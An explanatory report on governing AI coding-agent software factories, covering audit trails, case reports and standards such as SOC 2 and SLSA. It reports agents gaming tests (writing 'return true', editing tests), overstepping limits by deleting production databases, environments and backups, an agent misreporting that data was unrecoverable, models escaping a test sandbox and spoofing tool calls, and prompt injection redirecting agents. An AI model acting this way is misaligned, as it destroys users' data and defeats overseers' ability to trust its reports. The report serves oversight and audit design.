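# Governing AI software factories: verification, audit trails and accountability for changes made by agents

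## What a software factory is and what policy has to govern

A software factory is a pipeline in which AI agents turn a ticket or specification into tested code, and sometimes merge and deploy it, with little or no human supervision of each step. In older usage, the term meant a secure, automated build pipeline without AI agents, as in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Secure Software Factory Whitepaper*, which was based on the tools of early 2022. A company that runs the newer kind of factory still has its own rules about who may change what. It may have to show a customer, an auditor or a court that a given change followed those rules, even though no employee watched the agent work.

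### How a change reaches production

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, illustrate their record-keeping design with ticket FIN-3678, a numbered request for work at a company with an online order service. Customers' programs place orders by sending requests to one address, POST /api/orders. The ticket is for a rate limit on that address, so that no single client can flood it. Kainan and Hershman both work at JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools.

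A token bucket is a common way to limit requests. Each client gets a bucket that holds at most B tokens and refills at r tokens a second. Each accepted order uses one token, and the service rejects any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. A client can therefore place at most B + rt orders in any t seconds. With a bucket of 10 tokens and a refill rate of one token a second, the limit is 70 orders in any minute.

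Suppose first that a developer, Ada, does the work by hand. She copies the repository, the store that holds the company's code and its earlier versions, to her own machine and edits the files. She saves her edits as a commit, a bundle of changes with an author, a date and a unique identifier. Then she opens a pull request, a request for her colleagues to accept the commit into the main branch, the shared version from which the company builds its live service. Automated tests run. A colleague reads the diff, the line-by-line difference between old and new code, asks Ada about anything odd, and approves. The merge adds the commit to the main branch, and deployment installs the result in production, on the servers that customers use. Some companies deploy automatically after every merge, while in others a person decides when to release. Merge and deployment are the usual places for a gate, a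 point that a change passes only if stated conditions hold.

Kainan and Hershman point out that much of this depends on Ada staying around. Her name is on the commit, so the reviewer can ask her months later why she chose 10. Many companies also protect the main branch, so the hosting platform blocks a merge until the change passes a review or a required test, but reviewers still rely on an author who can explain the change.

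### What differs when an agent writes the change

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs tools and tests, and chooses its own next steps towards a software task. It works through a harness, a program that gives the model tools, context and permissions and logs its activity. For the rate limit, the harness sends the model Ada's prompt. The model outputs a tool call, for example to read the company's development guidelines, list the service's addresses or write to rate_limit.py. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the tests pass or the agent ends the attempt. In Kainan and Hershman's sample record, whose values are illustrative, three such sessions produce one commit in just under 20 minutes.

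That commit looks like any other and does not identify the model, harness or tools that produced it. An unapproved model could have written it, or a prompt injection (text planted in material the agent reads, to redirect the agent) could have altered it, and the diff would not show either. Once the session ends, reviewers have no human author to question about the change.

With a coding assistant, a developer asks for something, looks at the answer and decides what to do next. A software factory takes in a ticket and produces a finished pull request or a running service without a person deciding each step. The same model and harness can serve both uses, so an agent alone does not make a factory. The AI team at the software company StrongDM is an extreme case. Its rules forbid human review of code, as Willison reported in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026).

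Large technology companies now get most of their new code from AI. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and said that engineers approve this code. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the figure at 90% by early November. The shift extends beyond AI companies. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 40% of September's pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

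Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warns that these percentages depend on what is counted, such as whether one-off scripts are included, and that nobody knows how to convert them into a gain in engineers' speed. They also don't measure how much code comes out of factories, since they include code from engineers who accept an assistant's suggestions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a better sign of the strain on supervision. By August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

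### Who chooses the next step

*The Secure Software Factory* (2026), a reference architecture from Agent Baseline, an open project on agent security, sorts factories into three levels by who chooses the next step.

At Level 1 a developer does. Ada starts each run, reads what the agent produced and decides whether to run it again.

At Level 2, a predefined workflow takes over and the factory becomes a shared service. A new ticket, a schedule or another event can start a run. If ticket FIN-3678 arrives in the queue, the workflow launches a coding agent, opens a pull request, feeds review comments into another run and merges the result once a person or an automatic rule approves it.

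At Level 3, an orchestrator agent reads tickets, code and conversations, then chooses and plans the work and divides it among coding agents. It might assign the bucket to one agent and the tests to another. Monitoring agents watch the work as it happens. The danger is that by planning a step, the orchestrator also authorizes itself to take it. Agent Baseline therefore gives each coding agent its own identity and narrower authority for its part of the job, and keeps the same four boundaries around agents at every level.

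Willison's *The Five Levels* sets out in full the better-known scale, by the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro. Despite its name, the scale has six levels, from 0 ("spicy autocomplete") to 5 (the "dark" factory, a black box that turns specifications into software). Shapiro mostly ranks how closely people still look at the code, which can vary independently of who chooses the next step. A Level 2 workflow, for example, may wait for a human to read the code at every merge or at none. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a company's reported level of autonomy whether anyone read a change.

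### The bounded task

Whoever chooses the work, the agent needs a bounded task, meaning a piece of delegated work with a stated goal, a list of the systems the agent may use, acceptance checks, a budget, and conditions under which it must stop. *The agentic software factory* (Hall, 2026) gives a template close to this definition, with fields for the goal, testable acceptance criteria, the parts of the code that may change, the parts that look related but must not change, the earlier decisions that apply, and the point at which to stop and ask. Hall, a programmer writing from practice, would split any request that does not fit the template, such as "Make checkout better", or send it back to a human for design.

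The template has no field for money or time, and its scope field covers code rather than the databases and networks an agent might reach while writing it. Both matter once nobody is watching. Here is the rate-limit ticket with all five parts filled in, with invented details:

| Part | The rate-limit ticket |
|---|---|
| Goal | No client can place more than 10 orders in a burst, or more than one a second after that |
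| Permitted systems | Read the whole repository; write only to the order code and its tests; use a local test database; no access to production |
| Acceptance checks | The first 10 requests in a burst succeed and the next gets a "too many requests" reply; all existing order tests still pass |
| Budget | Two hours, and a fixed sum for use of the model |
| Stopping conditions | Stop and ask if the limit needs a new shared database or a change to any other address |

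Writing down what an agent is supposed to do takes a few minutes and gives later readers something to compare its behaviour with. Without that record, an auditor who establishes what the agent did still can't tell whether it was supposed to do it.

### Permitted, correct, and answered for

Three different things can go wrong with the rate limit, and a check for one of them will usually miss the other two.

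Policy for a software factory has to cover the agent's conduct as well as its output. Suppose the agent is looking for a sensible bucket size. It finds a password in a configuration file and queries the production database to see how often real customers order. It then writes flawless code that passes every test, and the diff is clean, but the agent has read customer data that the task put off limits. Agent Baseline likewise holds that passing tests do not show that an agent stayed within its authority.

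A change can be incorrect even when the agent follows every rule. Suppose the agent keeps the buckets in the memory of the server that runs the code. The limit works on one test machine, and the change passes every acceptance check. But production has four servers, each with its own buckets, so a client whose requests spread across them can place 280 orders in a minute instead of 70. Either the checks were too weak, or the agent should have seen that the limit needed a shared database and stopped to ask.

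If the limit turns away a large customer's orders on the busiest day of the year, somebody has to explain the change, repair it and perhaps pay for it. Kainan and Hershman's record has a mandatory field for an accountable owner, and their sample lists the same address, ada@myorg.com, as both owner and reviewer. Under separation of duties, whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve and release it. Whether the sample satisfies this rule depends on who made the change. Ada is an independent reviewer if the agent made it, but she has approved her own work if she made it by prompting the agent.

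Companies increasingly write policy as code, meaning rules that a program can decide from structured data. Kainan and Hershman note that a program can compare fields to check whether the record has an owner, whether the model is on an approved list and whether anyone logged a human review. Automatic gates therefore suit questions of permission and ownership fairly well, provided that somebody has filled in the fields truthfully. Comparing fields cannot establish whether the code does what a ticket asks for in prose, so correctness depends on tests and judgement.

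### Why a log is not yet evidence

Harnesses already keep transcripts of what their agents do, but Kainan and Hershman argue that storage is not the main audit problem. A company may hold thousands of transcripts and still be unable to tell which three sessions led to a faulty commit. Running the prompt again will not recover the history, because the same request can take a different path the next time. To serve as evidence about a change, a log needs a link to the exact version of the code that the session produced, and that link has to lapse when someone edits the code further. For example, if rate_limit.py has changed since it was tested, the old results are not evidence about the current version.

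It also matters who has custody of the records, because the harness runs where the agent runs. An agent that goes astray, or an attacker who controls it, may be able to affect what the harness records. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Even a log that no one has tampered with can be incomplete. If the logging program fails to capture the harness's refusal of a forbidden action, the commit still goes through and the refusal is missing from the file.

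Signing the log helps with part of this. An attestation is a signed statement that a named step happened to a named piece of software. A valid signature shows that a known signer produced the attestation and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false or leave out something relevant, and someone can still delete the file. To handle deletion, Kainan and Hershman rely on the gate, which should treat a missing record as a failure.

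They describe the parts of such a system but do not report any of it in operation, and Agent Baseline's architecture is a first version, still open for comment. Much of the writing on governing factories likewise consists of proposals, which can be examined for gaps but not yet for results. Case reports describe working factories, though often in their builders' words. Audit standards set out what a company must be able to prove, and experiments can measure how often a test or a reviewer catches a planted fault. Field data cover ordinary practice; for example, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity while code review became the bottleneck. Such data can show that reviews are taking longer, but not whether a particular change broke a company's rules. Measurement can inform the question of who should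 answer for such a change, but deciding it takes legal and ethical argument.

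## Case reports: factories without human review, and failures after AI-assisted changes

In February 2026 StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' servers and databases, published an account of a factory in which people neither write nor read the code. Elsewhere, agents open pull requests and a person merges them. Several companies have had to explain an outage or a deleted database after an agent had a part in the work. Few of the public accounts answer all the questions that apply to each case: what the task was, what the agent could reach, who approved the change, what record survived, what the company changed afterwards, and what people still dispute.

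### StrongDM's factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* is by McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer. He started the company's AI team on July 14, 2025 with fellow engineers Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. He traces the idea of a software factory to October 2024, when Anthropic released the second version of its Claude 3.5 model. With earlier models, mistakes accumulated over long runs of agent work until the program stopped working, but long runs with the new model began to improve the program.

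Besides banning human coding and human review, the team has a guideline for spending on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. McCarthy thinks a factory has room for improvement if its team has spent less than $1,000 per engineer on tokens that day.

Willison, who visited as an invited guest in October 2025, reports that the team was building software to manage users' permissions across connected services. A fault in such software can give an outsider access to every system it protects. He called security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

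The first attempts did not get far until the team added tests, and then the agent began writing code that passed the tests without doing its job. McCarthy's example is an agent that wrote "return true". Suppose a function has to decide whether a user may open a file, and the only test checks that an authorized user is allowed to. "Return true" passes that test, but it lets everyone open the file. Adding more tests to the codebase did not solve the problem, because an agent that can edit the code can usually edit the tests too, and can change either one to fit the other.

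The team's remedy was the scenario, a user's story from beginning to end. In an invented example, a new employee asks in Slack for access to a spreadsheet, gets it, and loses it on leaving the company. McCarthy says the team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, as machine-learning researchers hold back some data from training. Willison compares this to hiring an outside team of testers. The protection is only partial, because agents may be able to read the scenarios that aren't stored separately, and even a hidden scenario loses some of its independence if its results guide repeated rounds of coding.

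Scenarios also changed how the team measured success. Much of StrongDM's software has AI inside it, so the same scenario can go differently each time. In place of pass or fail, the team uses a score that it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

If 50 scenarios are each run 20 times and 980 of the 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, satisfaction is 98%. The 20 bad runs might be scattered across many scenarios, or they might all come from one that fails every time. If that scenario tests whether a departing employee loses access, 98% is a terrible result. McCarthy does not say what score a release must reach or whether some scenarios must never fail. A language model does much of the judging, so the score also depends on how reliable that model is, which experiments would need to measure.

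To run so many scenarios, the team had agents build working replicas of six outside services: Okta (which handles employee logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the team gave its agents a service's public documentation, and the agents wrote a program that imitated the service. To keep the copies faithful, Taylor aimed for full compatibility with the popular client libraries, the ready-made code developers use to connect to the real services. StrongDM's agents did not write those libraries, so the libraries provide an independent check on the replicas. With the replicas, the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the live services.

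But a replica can only expose faults that occur under conditions its builders thought to reproduce. The rate limit that worked on one server and failed on four would pass any number of scenarios in a test environment with one server.

No person approves the code, and McCarthy does not say who decides to release a version or which live systems the agents can reach. He says more about checking the product than about limiting what the agents do while they build it.

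StrongDM's record of its agents' work is more promising. The company released the program that stores the agents' conversations and tool outputs. The program has about 32,000 lines of code in three languages. Willison describes the store as immutable, meaning new entries do not overwrite old ones. An auditor could learn a lot from this history if each session is also linked to the commit it produced.

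McCarthy's figures nearly all measure effort, such as scenarios per hour, replicas built and dollars spent. He gives no count of defects, security incidents or customers, and no comparison with code that people had reviewed. Willison saw working demonstrations only three months after the team formed, which is good evidence that three people could get agents to build substantial software without reading the code, but demonstrations cannot establish that the software was secure. Willison also doubted the economics. Spending $1,000 a day comes to about $20,000 a month for each engineer, while he was paying $200 a month for his own agents.

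StrongDM was being sold when it described the factory. Delinea (2026), which also sells access controls, announced on January 15 that it had agreed to buy StrongDM. McCarthy's account followed on February 6, and *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) announced the completed purchase on March 5. Delinea promoted the deal on the strength of StrongDM's access product, so the sale is not evidence of how well the factory worked. It is unclear whether the factory kept running under the new owner.

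### When a person still merges

Most large companies don't go this far. Google, for example, says its engineers approve the code its AI writes. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes a factory that the team behind Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents, uses for much of its daily engineering. The factory sorts incoming bug reports and requests, reproduces the bugs, and turns them into tested pull requests. It also reviews changes and does scheduled upkeep, working for hours at a time without help. The team used it to build a version of its own harness in the programming language Rust.

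A pull request gives a company a convenient place for a human decision, but it doesn't determine how much that decision involves, as David Heinemeier Hansson made clear in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*. Hansson created the web framework Ruby on Rails and is chief technology officer of the software company 37signals. He also runs Omarchy, an open-source version of the Linux operating system. In three months he merged more than 1,000 pull requests into Omarchy, about 11 a day, and roughly 400 more were waiting.

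Hansson no longer reviews every request. His agents throw out the ones that are wrong, duplicated or badly made, test bug fixes on a simulated computer, and write him a summary of whatever is ready. He then decides whether to merge. For Omarchy's latest version, he checked the general shape of all the code and read the critical parts line by line, but he did not look at much of the user interface code.

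This seems a sensible way for one person to run a popular project, but it makes auditing harder, because the hosting site records the same merge by Hansson whether he studied each line or read a summary. A company that relies on human approval as a control would have to record what the approver looked at.

### Deleted databases

StrongDM's scenarios test finished software, so they would not stop an agent with a production password from doing damage while it works. Some of the worst known accidents happened this way.

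In July 2025, the agent on Replit, a service for writing and hosting programs, deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and nobody had approved the deletion. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from the exchanges Lemkin posted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

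The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, which still had the access it needed to delete the data. Masad's remedy limits that access by separating the two databases, so that an agent that ignores an instruction damages a test copy instead.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the site's network, its services and the database, which held years of course material. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data.

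Claude Code has settings that require approval before it acts. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion by letting it both make and carry out the changes. His explanation is among the more believable ones for an agent accident because no company disputes it and he had little to gain from giving it. The agent misidentified the system it was looking at but broke no instruction.

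Backups do not help if the agent can delete them too. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 in which an agent deleted a startup's production database and every backup of that storage with one command. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person watching the session to read the command and object.

### Amazon's outages

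Amazon has had two disputed episodes, and in both the company and the press tell different stories about the same events.

The earlier incident occurred in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, went down for 13 hours in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper found that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though such a change would normally require it. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem,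 which outsiders know only through the press. It then made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training.

In the later episode, Amazon's shopping site had four incidents of the highest severity in one week in March 2026. In one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, then devoted a weekly operations meeting to the failures. He told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

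*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that Amazon reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by their junior colleagues. This claim drew the most attention, and Amazon denied it, along with much else in the reporting. These articles include Amazon's replies, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gives its response on the December outage in full.

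| Point in dispute | What the press reported | What Amazon replied |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December outage | Engineers let Kiro act without intervention | User error: a misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence |
| A second AWS outage | Employees confirmed one that involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | At first, that it did not affect a customer-facing AWS service; later, that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false" |
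| AI's part in the retail outages | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and someone deleted the line before the meeting | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off | Junior and mid-level engineers would need it for AI-assisted changes | Amazon has no such requirement |

The two explanations for the December deletion are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The engineer's role had excessive permissions, and an agent working under that role used them to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done this, but that doesn't show that a person would have considered it a good way to fix the problem. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Under either explanation, a second approver could have stopped the deletion.

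Amazon pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization by default, so the agent's settings at the time of the incident are part of the evidence. To explain what happened, a postmortem would need to record whether Kiro had to ask and whether anyone answered, as well as the engineer's role.

The retail case is odder. Amazon says that in the one incident involving an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Yet Nolan also quotes the company as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The agent's advice surely contributed to the incident, even if the engineer should have checked it and the systems should have contained the error.

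A rule about AI-written code would also miss this kind of failure. If the engineer typed the change, a search of the code for an agent's work would find nothing. The useful evidence would be the session in which the agent gave its advice, the page it drew on and the date of that page. To prevent a repeat, a company has to maintain the documents its agents read and make someone responsible for them.

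Somebody may have deleted the line because it was wrong, or because it was embarrassing. The Financial Times could report the deletion only because it had seen both versions of the document. If an incident review kept its earlier drafts and recorded who changed them and why, an auditor could tell whether a deletion was a correction or a cover-up.

### Basecamp 5

37signals began letting designers build features with agents around February 2026, in the last stretch of work on Basecamp 5, its project-management product. The designers knew what they wanted, and the agents could write the code. Hansson told the Lex Fridman Podcast that many of the resulting pull requests could perhaps have been justified individually, but that together they "destroyed the architecture of the system". No outage followed, but programmers had to clean up the code by hand.

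Basecamp 5 was especially easy to harm this way. It is built on code that the company began in 2013, as Hansson explained in On Rails' *DHH*. A codebase that old depends on conventions that newcomers may not know. He also said that the entire test suite runs in 60 seconds on his machine. Fast tests are useful, but they check what the program does, so they can all pass while its structure gets steadily worse.

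The rate limit shows how this can happen. Suppose one designer's agent adds a limit on orders, another adds a separate limit on logins, and a third adds one on searches. Each limit works and has passing tests, and each diff looks reasonable to a reviewer. The company now has three ways of counting requests, stored in three places. Someone who later needs to exempt a large customer has to find and change all three, and may miss one.

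A merge gate compares one change with the current main branch. If every change adds a little duplication, the gate can pass them all, because no step adds up the total. Companies could deal with this by periodically reviewing the whole codebase, or by giving one person authority over its structure. 37signals had people who could recognize the damage and repair it. A company whose staff had stopped reading the code might not notice the damage until changes became slow and risky.

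Hansson concluded more narrowly that people who build with agents on a large existing codebase still need to be programmers if they want to keep its architecture. He added that things had changed a lot since February, and that many companies' human-written code is awful too. He did not say how many pull requests were involved, who approved them or how long the repair took. Still, his account is easier to believe because it counts against coding agents, and he is one of their most vocal enthusiasts.

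### The outages of November 2026

Woodruff counts seven organizations that had major outages over five days in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's email service failed, an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down, and customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Officials found no sign of an attack.

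Three unnamed people soon told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on rushed patches. According to them, AI models were finding security flaws so quickly that the fixes overwhelmed the systems they were meant to protect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats the report without independent confirmation and notes that administration officials called the outages unconnected. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, cites a somewhat firmer source, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, who linked both the NSA and bank outages to botched patches.

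Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the story misleading because the FAA, the NSA and JPMorgan had given other explanations. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), the NSA said service had temporarily worsened during scheduled routine maintenance. That does not quite contradict the story, since routine maintenance can include installing patches. Warner himself called his assessment preliminary and identified no common cause.

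Then, on November 24, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed his industry's recent glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A named executive speaking about his own business is better evidence than three anonymous sources, though a bank would also rather say that it patched too eagerly than that it neglected its systems. The explanation is therefore fairly well supported for Bank of America and less well supported for the rest of the industry.

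Even if it is right everywhere, these reports describe AI finding flaws and people doing much of the fixing, not failures of software factories. Bank of America put 3,000 employees and 1,000 outside contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, Forlini reports. The effect of volume does carry over to factories. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, roughly eight times as many as a year earlier. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch touches. Factories put their approvers in the same position when they produce changes faster than anyone can trace the effects.

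Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the company's own outage to a different cause, a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their email. The defect did no harm until three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the company's Teams service had moved to the same servers, and North America was at its busiest. Servers then stopped responding, and the system redirected their users to the remaining servers, which overloaded those as well. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateways were out. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage lasted almost 24 hours and reached 74 countries.

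An update in July had introduced the defect. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs, so testing was again unlikely to reveal the fault. Woodruff notes that the usual ways to undo a bad release were useless because the change was months old. Companies sometimes discard detailed logs after a few weeks, but finding out in November how the July update came about would have required records kept for at least four months.

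Microsoft said that AI agents played no part in the outage, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue* (2026). Woodruff believes this and thinks people who properly followed the old process wrote the faulty code. He may well be right, but outsiders have to take Microsoft's word for it because they have no provenance record showing who or what wrote the July update and by what steps.

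### Missing counts and interested witnesses

Woodruff argues that unreviewed AI code is dangerous but concedes that nobody can point to an outage it caused. The deletions at Replit and AWS are not counterexamples, because the agents there did harm by acting on live systems. However, a company could suffer an outage from AI-written code without knowing that AI wrote it, because an ordinary commit does not identify the model behind it.

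We also can't calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many changes agents made. Suppose that two AWS outages really did involve agents. That would be one outage per 500 changes if agents made 1,000 changes to production in that period, but one per 500,000 if they made a million. A fair judgement would also need the rate for engineers working without agents on changes of similar difficulty. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at four large cloud companies since 2020, 19 of them in 2026, but it doesn't include how many changes the companies made each year, so it can't show whether changes became more likely to cause outages.

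The cases are also a skewed sample, because a shop that stops taking orders makes the news and a bad change caught in review usually doesn't. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's database if released. Other mistakes, such as a permission rule that grants slightly too much access, might go unnoticed for years. StrongDM hasn't said anything about defects, so it may have had very few or may not have found them yet.

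Nearly all the sources for these cases have a stake in them. StrongDM was being sold to a security company. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a target for 80% of its engineers to use it every week. The employees who contradicted Amazon spoke anonymously. A company's actions are harder to dismiss than its statements when those actions inconvenience it. Amazon denied that AI had caused the December outage, but it still required engineers to get a colleague's review before they could access production.

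## Rules and audit standards: the evidence a software change must leave

Auditors were testing for second reviews, like the one Amazon introduced after its December outage, long before coding agents existed. The rules behind those tests apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change, and they mostly call for the same evidence: an authorized request, test results, approval from someone other than the author, and a record of what the company released.

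Some compliance rules name a human, while others name only the company, and this difference determines how much of the work a factory can hand to agents. Kainan and Hershman therefore go too far when they argue that every compliance control in software development assumes a human made the decision.

### Changes to financial systems

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies whose shares trade on US markets. Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches errors. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls.

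The Act affects software indirectly, because programs calculate many of the figures in the accounts, and an auditor cannot rely on those figures if anyone could have quietly altered the programs. Auditors therefore test IT general controls, which govern who can access a system, how it runs and how it changes. A typical change control requires an approved request, passing tests, approval by someone who did not write the code, and release through an account that the author cannot use.

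If the order service in ticket FIN-3678 feeds the company's revenue figures, it probably falls under these controls. The agent that wrote the rate limit could also edit the code that records accepted orders, and a mistake there could distort the accounts. The rate limit itself would hardly affect them, because a rejected order is not a sale.

A change-management work paper from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, makes an application's users mainly responsible for authorizing changes to it. Authorization is the decision to make a change, while approval is the decision that the finished change is ready. If a factory's orchestrator agent chooses its own work, a person may approve every merge without having authorized any of the projects. The paper also calls for keeping authorization records for at least as long as the system runs, which would have covered Microsoft's faulty July update.

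A company can still pass its audit if an approval is missing. The auditor asks whether a material error in the accounts could reasonably get past all the controls together. For example, a monthly comparison of orders with cash received might catch an error that the merge gate missed. If no control would catch such an error, the company has a material weakness, and management must disclose it and cannot call the company's controls effective.

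### The change criterion in SOC 2

Many software companies have no duties under Sarbanes-Oxley but have customers who want a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant writes the report after examining the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Customers learn from it whether the controls are suitably designed and operating effectively (Journal of Accountancy podcast, 2026).

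The criterion for changes is CC8.1, which Cyberday's *CC8.1* reproduces: the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes". The criterion applies to data, infrastructure and procedures as well as software, so an edit to an agent's permissions or standing instructions could count as a change.

CC8.1 gives all these jobs to the company and does not mention a human. Its "points of focus" guide the auditor's judgement. The one on approval calls only for a process that approves changes before implementation, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*. The criteria also let the company choose its controls, as Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. A company could therefore let a program approve low-risk changes, and the auditor would judge whether that control is good enough.

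The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, interprets them to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. A coding agent tests its own work on every run. Those tests are useful during development, but under this interpretation the company also needs a test that the agent did not write or control. Wolf & Company calls the revisions new requirements. Colby correctly points out that the criteria themselves did not change, but a company whose auditor shares Wolf & Company's view should still expect to be asked about independent testing.

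The US government's catalogue of security controls, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a similar control, CM-3. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi publishes its own version, and in *CM-3(2) Testing, Validation, and Documentation of Changes* it expects the "individuals or groups" who run tests to understand the organization's security and privacy policies. An auditor could check that a harness gave an agent those policies, but showing that the agent understood them would be harder.

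### The SLSA source track

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a voluntary specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. Version 1.2 includes a source track, which grades how well a company controls changes to its code. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

| Level | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system that identifies each version of the code |
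| 2 | A preserved history and signed evidence of who changed what, and when |
| 3 | A platform that continuously enforces the company's chosen technical rules |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted persons to every change on protected branches |

The company chooses its own rules at Level 3, so a factory without human review, like StrongDM's, could in principle reach it. But the rules must apply without a break, a requirement SLSA calls continuity. If someone turns off a required test for one merge, the company can claim that control only from the next version the test protects.

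At SLSA Level 4, a change "MUST be agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". SLSA defines a trusted person as "A human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes", so an agent cannot count as one of the two.

The two people can be an uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent submits the rate limit under its own identity, two people must review it, but only one colleague has to review the same code if Ada submits it under her name. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to let agents work through employees' accounts, which makes it harder to find out later who wrote what.

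SLSA defines a separate role for automation called the trusted robot, which is "Automation authorized by the organization to act in explicitly defined contexts". No one person may be able to influence its identity or codebase unilaterally. A company may "grant a Trusted Robot a perpetual exception to a policy", for example by letting it merge changes without two-person review. SLSA's examples of trusted robots are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a program uses.

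A coding agent could meet part of this definition, since a company can give it an identity and require two people to approve any edit to its harness or instructions. But its behaviour also depends on its model, which the vendor may replace, and on whatever text it reads. A prompt injection in a bug report can redirect the agent without changing its codebase. A literal reading of the definition might admit such an agent, but that would defeat the condition's purpose of stopping any one party from controlling the robot.

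Dependabot is also open to outside influence, since whoever controls a package controls the code in its next update, so it differs from an agent only in degree. An agent that only corrects spelling in documentation might reasonably qualify as a trusted robot, but one that takes any ticket in the queue hardly works in "explicitly defined contexts". Trusted status lets a robot's changes skip review but does not make the robot a reviewer.

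A customer who sees a claim of Level 4 should therefore ask which robots have exceptions. The specification's list of labels for signed summaries will not help, because it stops at Level 3. But companies can add their own labels, and it would be more honest to add one that means "reviewed by a separate agent" than to treat the agent as a trusted person.

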